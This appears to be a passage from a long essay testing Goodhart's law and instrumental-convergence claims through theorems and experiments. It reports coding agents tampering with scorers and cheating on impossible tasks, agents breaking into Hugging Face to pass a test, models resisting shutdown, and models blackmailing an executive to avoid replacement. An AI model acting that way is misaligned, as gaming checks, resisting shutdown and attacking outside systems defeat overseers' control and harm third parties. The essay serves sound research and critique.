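People state the claim in three strengths. The mildest form is that the options with the best proxy scores are worth less than their scores suggest. A stronger form adds that their true value stops rising and then falls as optimization continues. In the strongest form, true value falls below where it started, so it would have been better not to optimize. Evidence for the mildest form doesn't establish the strongest one.

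### From monetary targets to four mechanisms

The claim goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who worked at the Bank of England. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his 1975 remark that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people put pressure on them to control something. He had monetary policy in mind. British data from the 1960s showed a fairly stable relationship between interest rates and the amount of money people held, and officials hoped to use it to steer the money supply. The relationship broke down in the early 1970s. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its better-known wording in a 1997 essay on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither wording specifies how much pressure is needed or how soon the collapse should come.

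In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. In the regressional kind, the proxy is an imperfect guide to the goal, as when a basketball coach picks players by height alone. In the extremal kind, the proxy correlates with the goal in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. In the causal kind, the two correlate only because something else affects both, so raising the proxy doesn't advance the goal. In the adversarial kind, someone deliberately games the proxy.

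*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the length of a chatbot's answers to illustrate two of these mechanisms. In the extremal case, longer answers are better throughout the training examples, so a system that learns to score answers may keep giving higher scores to longer ones, even at absurd lengths. In the causal case, informative answers merely happen to be longer, so padding an answer will raise its score without improving it.

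With four mechanisms to choose from, a defender of Goodhart's law can explain almost any disappointing result afterward. Each mechanism is easier to test on its own. For example, an experimenter can pad answers with empty sentences and see whether the score rises. If it doesn't, the causal explanation is wrong for that proxy, whether or not the other three hold.

### When a proxy cannot be exploited

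Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether any proxy is completely safe. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance. They call a proxy hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would rather have two clean rooms. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no set of rooms then scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner.

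The two-room reward is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else scores 0.5 on this reward and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and nothing else scores 0 but is worth 1, so the two-room reward favors the worse policy.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this always happens when the robot can choose among all policies, with two exceptions. A proxy that gives every policy the same score is unhackable, but it is useless. A proxy that ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does is also unhackable. (Their abstract mentions only constant rewards, but the theorem allows both.)

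The argument is short for policies that can flip a weighted coin at the start and stick to the result. If the proxy is unhackable, some policy is best by both measures and some policy is worst by both. A coin that chooses between them can produce any value in between. Suppose a third policy is worth as much as a coin with a 60% chance of choosing the best policy, but scores only as much on the proxy as a coin with a 40% chance. A fair coin then scores higher on the proxy than the third policy but is worth less, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy is unhackable, then, each policy's value and proxy score must match those of the same coin, and the two rankings are identical. A geometric proof extends the result to policies without memory.

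The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. It still applies if the robot is limited to policies that nearly maximize the proxy. If the robot is limited to a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but the owner still has to find it.

Since this is a theorem, no training run could contradict it. It shows that an exploitable difference exists for almost every proxy, not that any training process will find it. Skalse and colleagues concede that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition of hackability also counts cases that hardly matter. For example, a robot that learns to wash dishes scores better on its proxy than one that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, but this is not a realistic concern when training a dishwashing robot.

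Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a less strict definition in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). Under this definition, a proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. Researchers can test that by training a system. Skalse and colleagues cite a similar experiment, in which Alexander Pan and colleagues built faulty proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. The proxies in the other four were presumably hackable in the strict sense too.

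### Why the shape of the error matters

Suppose each option's true value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy adds an independent error from the same distribution. Among 1,000 options, the highest proxy score will be about 4.6 on average. Since value and error vary equally, each contributes half of that on average, so the option with that score has a true value of about 2.3. The highest true value among the 1,000 options is about 3.2 on average.

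Searching harder widens the gap between score and true value, but the true value keeps rising. The highest-scoring of 10 options has a score of 2.2 and a true value of 1.1, while the highest-scoring of a million has a score of 6.9 and a true value of 3.4. In this case, the mild form of the claim is true but the stronger forms are false. Gao and colleagues proved a general version, in which the share of the score that reflects true value equals true value's share of the total variance.

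Now suppose that every error is at least 1 and that the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. One error in a thousand exceeds 10, and one in a million exceeds 100. The top-scoring option of 1,000 is now worth only about 0.4, and the top-scoring option of a million about 0.04, so a harder search produces a worse result.

This is because an option can score above 20 through a huge true value or a huge error. The chance of a true value above 20 is less than one in 10⁸⁸, while the chance of an error above 20 is one in 8,000. Nearly every option with such a score therefore has a large error and an ordinary true value. If errors were normally distributed, large errors would be as rare as large true values, and an option that scored 20 would most likely have a true value of 10 and an error of 10.

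Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this holds for independent errors with sufficiently heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare. As the required score rises, the average true value of the options that reach it returns to the average for all options. If the errors have light tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of those options grows without bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) has a similar result for power-law errors. If the errors have a thicker tail than the goal, score and goal are negatively correlated among the options with the highest scores.

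Kwa and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train a chatbot to score well with the reward model. To limit the damage from errors in the reward model, developers usually penalize the chatbot for moving far from its original behavior, as measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of answers before and after training. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty can fail when the errors have heavy tails. A chatbot could behave as before almost all the time and very rarely give an answer with an enormous mistaken score. Its average score would then be high and its KL divergence close to zero, but its answers would be no better than before.

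Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, and the scores of both seemed to have light tails. One model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chatbot were roughly normally distributed, and a search for texts with extreme scores found only modest scores. But the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

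Light tails are also not enough if the size of the error depends on the true value. Suppose that only mediocre options, with true values between −1 and 1, have errors, and that these errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. Every other option's score equals its true value. The errors average zero at every true value, but the options with the highest scores are nearly all mediocre, because an error of 9 is far more likely than a true value of 10.

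To predict what will happen to true value, the theorist therefore has to know how common extreme errors are and which options have them. This is Hayek's data problem. The theorist knows how the outcome depends on the errors, but the errors that matter most are too rare to show up in ordinary tests.

### Curves that rise and fall

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens to true value as optimization continues. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights as the "gold" standard instead. It labeled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on the labels. Then they optimized a chatbot against one of the smaller models and checked its answers with the gold model.

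They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, produces n answers and keeps the one that the small model scores highest. In both cases, the gold score at first rose and then fell, while the small model's own scores were much slower to level off. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot. The gold score for best-of-n followed

R = d(α − βd),

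where α is how fast the score rises at first and β is how strongly the losses grow. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β log d). To take illustrative values, with α = 1 and β = 0.2 the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. It returns to its starting level at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers.

They settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then ran the experiment with 60,000. The formula turned a loose claim about exploitation into a numerical forecast that could have failed, and it predicted the new results well. The curves also refuted the simplest explanation, that the only problem was independent normal noise, as in the example with 1,000 options. Such noise alone could never have made the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward models' errors depended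 on the quality of the answers.

In some respects, the result still looks like what Hayek expected of complex fields. He thought that a relation between two variables holds only for given values of the others, and α and β did change with the reward model. But they changed smoothly, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for reward models of different sizes. They could also look up the true value of any answer, which is impossible outside the laboratory.

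"Strong optimizer" is ambiguous. A chatbot with 6 billion weights gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the two had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n for the same effect. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence cannot be used to compare the strength of different methods, so even in this setting the claim has no common scale for optimizer strength.

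They also warned that the formulas might fail once systems are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. The experiment did not capture mistakes in human judgment, because the gold model was correct by definition.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that later researchers found the same rise and fall when they trained directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. Others found that combining several reward models reduces the problem. According to the title of one of these studies, such combinations "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

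Aouad and colleagues themselves asked how much the number of comparisons matters, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe with a formula. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the fraction of possible answers that suit a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the limit. More comparisons raise it, but slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

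They then repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion weights and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gain grew with √(log M), which fitted the results far better than M or √M did. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about equally well, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the result with human preferences or by training a chatbot.

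### Cheating by current models

Models that write and run code can exploit a proxy in more ways than a chatbot can, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs on a set of general software tasks and in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks. METR thought o3 probably cheated more often on the research tasks because it could see the whole scoring program. If so, how often a model cheats depends heavily on its opportunity to do so.

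*ImpossibleBench* (2025) tests models on impossible coding tasks, so any model that passes must have cheated. Leading models often did, and stronger models generally cheated more. This is some of the most direct evidence that strong optimizers exploit proxies, though stronger models also differ in their training.

By 2026 cheating was also common on long tasks. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that would take eight hours or longer involved cheating. This figure isn't directly comparable with those for o3, because it covers only successful runs and comes from different models and tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) criticizes the usual way of measuring reward hacking, in which another AI model reads a record of the run and decides whether it involved cheating. Such a judge can miss cheating,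 so these rates may be too low.

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model can complete half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

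METR got three very different time horizons, depending on how it scored these runs. Counting cheating as failure gave about 11.3 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement of the model's abilities, and notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

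The most serious case came in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of them had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They also believed, apparently wrongly, that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so much of their effort went into satisfying that check.

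The incident fits the claim about proxies closely. Agents under pressure to score well tried to get the score without doing the task. But nobody could have used the claim to predict that the agents would cooperate or attack another company. METR worked from a large but incomplete set of messages and records and relied on AI systems for much of the analysis.

### What would count against the claim

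The mild form of the claim, that high scores overstate true value, rules out many outcomes. If a proxy has independent errors, the highest-scoring options should on average be worth less than their scores, and finding no such gap in a large sample would refute this. But any statistician would predict the same thing, so we learn little about AI when the prediction succeeds.

The claim that true value must eventually fall is false as a general law, because true value keeps rising when the errors are independent and normal. A defender therefore has to say which proxies the claim covers. For reward models trained on a fixed set of comparisons, the claim is that the gold score will peak and then decline, and that the peak will be higher with a larger reward model or more comparisons. Opposite results would have counted against it. Unless a defender states how much optimization is enough, someone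 could excuse any rising curve by saying that nobody had optimized hard enough, just as one can always wait for another toss of Popper's coin.

For AI agents, the equivalent prediction is that a model will cheat more when cheating raises its score and solving the task honestly is harder. Researchers could give the same model pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the scoring program has a flaw the model can find. They could also compare models of different ability on identical tasks. If more capable models regularly cheated less given the same opportunities, that would contradict the pattern *ImpossibleBench* found.

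A defender of the claim could explain away such a result by saying that the better models had learned to hide their cheating. METR raised this possibility about models after GPT-5.6 Sol, writing that it might worry more if they showed far fewer undesirable tendencies. The worry is reasonable, but then both more and less cheating would count as confirming the claim. Impossible tasks help because a passing score shows that the model cheated, even if its reasoning doesn't. METR also argues that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to check whether training had taught a model to avoid detection.

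Even a well-tested version of the claim can't be used to predict when true performance will fall. It can collapse suddenly when the optimizer becomes slightly stronger, as Pan and colleagues found in some of their settings, and a test that stops just before that point would give no warning.

The size of the harm is also uncertain. In Kwa and colleagues' model, heavy-tailed independent errors remove the benefit of optimization but leave the result no worse than average. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, losses grow without limit, although nobody has optimized far enough to test whether the formula holds for such large losses. In a 2026 model by Henrik Marklund and colleagues, an agent's pursuit of a goal over a very large space of outcomes probably ends in catastrophe. The models make different assumptions about the errors and the range of available outcomes, and observers can rarely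 check these assumptions for a system in use.

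## The claim that agents seek power and resources

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently broke in only to get a passing score. Alignment theorists had expected this kind of behavior for years.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a harmless goal does not make an AI harmless. For example, he thought a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being switched off and try to break into other machines. He expected nearly all advanced systems to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid damage and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

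In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom combined this idea with the thesis that an agent at any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal. He listed means that would help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", among them survival, better technology and resources. From this he inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these means.

### Three claims in one

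Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often confuse. The usefulness claim is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The pursuit claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably seek power. The catastrophe claim is that they will seek enough power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

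An agent will not necessarily pursue power and resources just because they would be useful to it. Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him reach his goals, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would just delay the milk by gathering resources first.

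The pursuit claim does not imply the catastrophe claim either. Thorstad wants money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people want to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

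### Shutting down or continuing

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give the argument a mathematical basis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In a small example, an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or continue, which lets it choose one of three others, A, B and C. Whichever outcome it picks lasts forever. The reward measures how much the agent values each outcome.

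Suppose we know nothing about the agent's goal, so we draw the four rewards independently from one distribution in which ties don't occur. Each outcome then has a one-in-four chance of being the best. Continuing is the right choice whenever A, B or C is best, so it is right three times in four. If continuing led to 99 outcomes instead of three, it would be right 99 times in 100. The agent continues because the outcome it values most is probably one it can reach only by continuing, and this holds even if it has no fear of death.

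Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over possible goals. If each outcome's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down gets 0.5 on average, while one that can still choose among three outcomes gets the highest of three such rewards, which averages 0.75.

The full theorem does not require independent rewards. An agent that values shutting down at 10 and the three other outcomes at 3, 2 and 1 will shut down. But there are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four outcomes, and only six give the 10 to shutting down. In the other 18, the agent continues. For any goal, at least as many of its rearrangements favor continuing as favor shutting down.

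The theorem also covers environments with many steps and random events. Suppose a corridor on the left leads to two rooms and a corridor on the right leads to three, and the agent can stay in whichever room it likes best. If we pair each left-hand room with a different room on the right and swap the rewards within each pair, any goal that made left the better choice now makes right the better choice. Goals that favor the left therefore cannot outnumber goals that favor the right. The argument works whenever the options on one side contain a relabeled copy of the options on the other. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of situations within reach, so most ways of assigning rewards to the game's situations favor staying alive.

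The proof compares goals by swapping rewards and counts each rearrangement once. Moving from "most rearrangements" to "probably" requires assuming that each one is equally likely, and the conclusion depends mostly on this symmetry assumption. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify good rewards. A designer who rewards an AI for shutting down on request is aiming for one of the six exceptions. The result also depends on the agent caring about differences between the outcomes. If it is indifferent between A, B and C, they amount to a single outcome, and continuing is best only half the time.

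Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they write that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. Their theorems are about agents that always make the best possible choice in a fully visible environment with a finite number of situations.

Even such agents do not always seek power in the paper's sense. In one small example, one move leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3. But the first move is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals, because it is a detour for the others.

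### Gallow's random desires

Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but he attaches them to complete descriptions of how the world could go, including which choices the agent made. He proves that a random agent facing a single decision between two acts is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one brings great wealth and the other none.

He still finds three biases. The first is toward acts that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent can choose between two acts with certain results and a third whose result is decided by a coin toss between two others. If the values of all four results come from the same normal distribution, each certain act is best about 35% of the time and the coin toss about 30%, because an average of two values is less likely to be extreme than a single value. The second bias is toward keeping one's present desires.

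The third bias is toward acts that leave more choices for later, as in the case of shutting down. Gallow imagines a game in which an agent sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. A random agent will probably wait on the first day, because at least one of the many later prizes is probably better than the first.

Gallow argues that this bias is not a drive to survive. In another of his games, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. A random agent is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing leads to more choices. He is also unsure whether eliminating humanity would leave an AI with more choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on it. An act can also be more likely than an alternative and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a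 number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely choose either.

Philosophers also dispute the bias toward keeping one's desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has.

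Gallow's results depend heavily on what he counts as a random desire. Suppose an agent can take one bar of metal or two, and must then make it all into clips or all into nails. An agent that wants as many clips as possible, or as many nails as possible, will take two bars. But if we draw a separate random value for each of the four results (clips or nails, from one bar or two), the agent will prefer two bars only half the time. Goals that people can describe usually attach value to a few features of the world, as the goal of making many clips does, and more resources usually produce more of those features. Gallow could answer that Bostrom's own thesis about goals gives no reason to expect an AI to want anything describable. If so, Bostrom's defenders need a positive reason to expect describable goals, and they can't get one from ignorance about the AI.

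### When power cannot rank the options

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the claim. Tarsney assumes that the process that generates an agent's goals favors no outcome in advance, excludes no range of goals, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. He also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

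For Tarsney, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and something more, a random agent is more likely than not to prefer it. Survival usually gives an agent more options in this way, because a living agent can do nothing and get roughly what it would have got by dying. Free information does too, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. If the better position extends the range in every direction, as extra money might if it helped with every goal, then any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it, and will accept some risk to reach it.

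This last result comes closest to Hayek's pattern predictions, because it holds for every goal except total indifference. The figure of three in four instead relies on an assumption about how likely each goal is, in place of the missing facts about the agent's goal.

The result that holds for every goal rarely applies, because almost every real choice involves giving something up. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. His example has four possible outcomes and two options. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving a one-third chance of each of the others. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one half, leaving a one-sixth chance of each of the rest.

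An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It expects 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second, so it chooses the first, which rules out the bad outcome. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It expects 1/3 from the first option and 1/2 from the second, so it chooses the second, which raises the chance of the good outcome. Someone who doesn't know how common each kind of agent is can't predict the choice. The economist had a similar problem in the apple market when supply might have moved in either direction.

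### Agents close to absolute power

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, whatever it wants. Nobody will ever have that much power, but he shows that near-absolute power is almost as attractive.

How much an agent will risk for power still depends on its goal. Suppose the four outcomes are equally likely if the agent does nothing, a successful bid for power lets it choose the outcome, and a failed bid brings the outcome it likes least. The agent that is easy to please expects 0.75 from doing nothing, so it will try only if its chance of success is above 75%. The agent that is hard to please expects 0.25 and will try if its chance is above 25%. An agent that expected 0.99 would try only if its chance were above 99%.

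Tarsney concludes that the claim predicts more about AIs with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about AIs in a world like today's, where no one can realistically expect that and pursuing power requires sacrifices. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends ordering a pizza would all go along with any suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, more power for one usually means less for the rest.

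### Thorstad's Dreamland

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't support the catastrophe claim. He thinks it mostly addresses a later step in the argument, whether an AI that was already seeking control would let people switch it off. The theorem's notion of power is also much broader than power over people. An agent that wants to save whales will try to put itself in a good position to save them, and that is power-seeking in the theorem's sense. This objection applies more to people who cite the theorem as evidence of catastrophe than to Turner and colleagues, who did not claim to have proved more.

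His second objection replaces shutdown in the small case with Dreamland, a set of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and continuing still leads to A, B or C, the best of the twelve outcomes is in Dreamland three times in four. By the reasoning that made agents resist shutdown, most agents would now enter Dreamland, so developers could remove the danger by adding harmless states.

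Thorstad expects defenders to reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, and would value them about equally. He is sympathetic to that reply but thinks it gives up the counting argument, since the number of states no longer matters. Defenders can keep part of their case, because most goals that people can describe do distinguish between the futures in which an agent goes on acting, and do not distinguish between nine ways of counting sheep. But that is a claim about what goals are like, and it needs separate evidence.

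Thorstad also says that rearranging an agent's goals tells us little about the actual agent. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would give him a robber's values, but he could not easily have ended up with them, and listing a hundred more crimes he might have committed would not make him more likely to commit one.

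Thorstad is equally skeptical of the informal argument that training will produce badly misaligned agents. He argues that misalignment comes in degrees, and that an AI that overvalues green tea is misaligned without being dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care very little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed everything. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

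This is weak evidence, because a model that can explain why an act is wrong may still do it. Capable coding models presumably understand that they should not tamper with tests, but they often tamper with them anyway.

### Goals that training produces

Theorems about "most goals" don't by themselves show which goals training produces, because training doesn't pick goals at random. Training GPT-4o on bad advice from any field brought out the same toxic persona, which suggests that training selects from a fairly narrow range of goals. Turner himself has said in online comments that the paper could mislead people into thinking optimal policies are relevant to predicting what training produces.

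In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to connect the theorem to training. They assumed that an agent ends up with a random goal from among those consistent with its training rewards, and proved that the agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

Suppose that, in the small case, training has taught the agent to prefer shutting down to both A and B, and C appears only after training. If C's value is an independent draw from the same distribution, C has a 25% chance of being the best of the four outcomes, so the chance that the agent continues falls from 75% to 25%. With nine new outcomes instead of one, it rises back to 75%. On this model, training in familiar situations protects against power-seeking, but the protection weakens as the agent gains new options.

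The model assumes that training does not affect how the agent values an outcome it has never encountered. An agent that has learned to shut down when asked might apply that lesson to new outcomes too, and then the new options would not matter. Developers would have to run experiments to find out how far such lessons carry over, since the theorem does not settle this.

### What the three claims forbid

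The claim that power is useful rules out almost nothing if power means the ability to reach one's goals. Gallow remarks that birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are just as useful, provided they have no downside. The claim rules out somewhat more if it names a resource. "Extra computing time helps with most tasks" would be false if agents with more of it usually did worse, but hardly anyone expects that.

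The pursuit claim rules out more, though Omohundro's phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" could excuse any failure. If an AI shows no interest in resources, someone can always say that its training must have counteracted the drive. Whoever makes the claim should therefore say beforehand which kinds of training count as counteracting the drive. The directional version, which compares paired tasks, is more useful. It says that the same agent should seek power more often when power is easier to get or helps more with its assigned goal. An agent that merely imitated ambitious characters in its training data would not show this pattern, or would show it less strongly.

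The catastrophe claim would be false if an AI had a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and little to lose by trying, but didn't try. Nobody has knowingly observed an AI in that position. If a current system doesn't try to take control, that is weak evidence against the claim, because the attempt would probably fail, so an agent with almost any goal would have reason to wait. Tarsney's exception therefore makes the claim most definite in a situation where no one could safely test it.

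Thorstad's objections suggest a further condition, that the AI gives little weight to what happens to people. This condition makes the claim hard to deny but also much weaker. An agent that cares little about people and can easily take control will usually do so, for the reasons Tarsney gives. How often training produces such an agent remains in dispute, and none of the theorems settles it.

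## Tests for power seeking in current AI models

The theorems do not establish which goals training produces. Researchers have therefore put current models in situations where extra access or resources, or staying switched on, would be useful, and counted how often the models sought them.

### Resisting shutdown

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave thirteen models a series of math problems. The models ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

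When a clearer prompt told the models to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Its rate fell to 2% once the prompt gave that instruction priority over "literally any other instruction".

Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models had not known which instruction took priority. The team rebuilt the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a stricter measure that counted any response except immediately running the command as a failure to comply. Gemini complied in 7% of runs when the prompt gave no warning of the shutdown message, and in 84% when the prompt mentioned it and asked for compliance. When the team rewrote the prompt to give the shutdown order priority and explain how to obey it, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied in all 1,000 runs where the prompt added that a newer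 model would replace it. With the same prompts, o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

In another version, the shutdown order came only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models always complied. They resisted only when a shutdown would have kept them from finishing the task. A member of the Palisade team agreed that the models were mostly trying to finish the task, and said the team had never claimed that the models wanted to survive.

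Some defenders of instrumental convergence say this is what the thesis predicts. They argue that an AI can work out anew in each conversation that a shutdown would interrupt its task, without any lasting wish to survive. The DeepMind team replied that such a motive is much easier to control, because a sentence in the prompt can override it. Both points are reasonable, but the experiment gives the thesis little support, because a model that simply followed its first instruction until someone clearly canceled it would behave the same way.

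A 2025 experiment at Anthropic is harder to explain as models persisting with a task. Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models access to a fictional company's emails, from which each model could learn that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Most models blackmailed the executive even in a version that gave them no explicit goal and described a replacement with the same aims. But the scenario left them few other ways to avoid replacement. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive, based on this experiment and one other. Neither experiment tested whether models acquire resources or take precautions long before a threat appears.

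Models may also be imitating people. Fortune (2026) describes University of California tests in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might have learned from human writing to protect others. An AI whose only goal was to finish its own task would usually have no reason to protect other models.

### Washoe, Nim and scheming models

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace had similar hopes for his chimpanzee Nim. Then he recorded every exchange and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs. One of Nim's 16-sign "sentences" consisted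 entirely of requests for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute study claims of "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They argue that much of the evidence is anecdotal, that many studies lack control conditions, and that researchers rarely define beforehand what would count as scheming. They also criticize researchers for describing models as having beliefs and desires that the experiments haven't established. For example, one study reported that models hacked a chess game to beat a strong opponent. o3 rewrote the board in 74% of games, but the study's definition of hacking also covered unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones.

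The shutdown experiments are also open to the criticism that their instructions conflicted, since they asked a model both to finish its problems and to let itself be switched off. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, may waver between the two, and nobody would consider that a threat to humanity. An experimenter could test whether models waver as often over desserts as over shutdown. If they do, a wish to survive isn't needed to explain the shutdown results.

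A researcher who had worked on several of the criticized studies, including the blackmail experiment, accepted much of this. They agreed that anyone estimating how likely a behavior is needs control conditions, but argued that some studies instead test whether a model always follows its developer's rules, which a single failure is enough to refute. That is a good defense of the blackmail experiment, but it doesn't support the claim that agents tend to seek power, because that claim is about rates.

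The researcher rejected the complaint about mental language, arguing that a chatbot plays a character and that one can describe what the character wants without claiming that the underlying network wants it. Summerfield and colleagues had used a similar comparison to argue the opposite, since an actor who plays a gangster on stage may be harmless at home. Who is right depends largely on how consistently a model behaves across settings. Two tests from 2026 measured this by varying the setting and keeping everything else fixed.

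### SysAdmin

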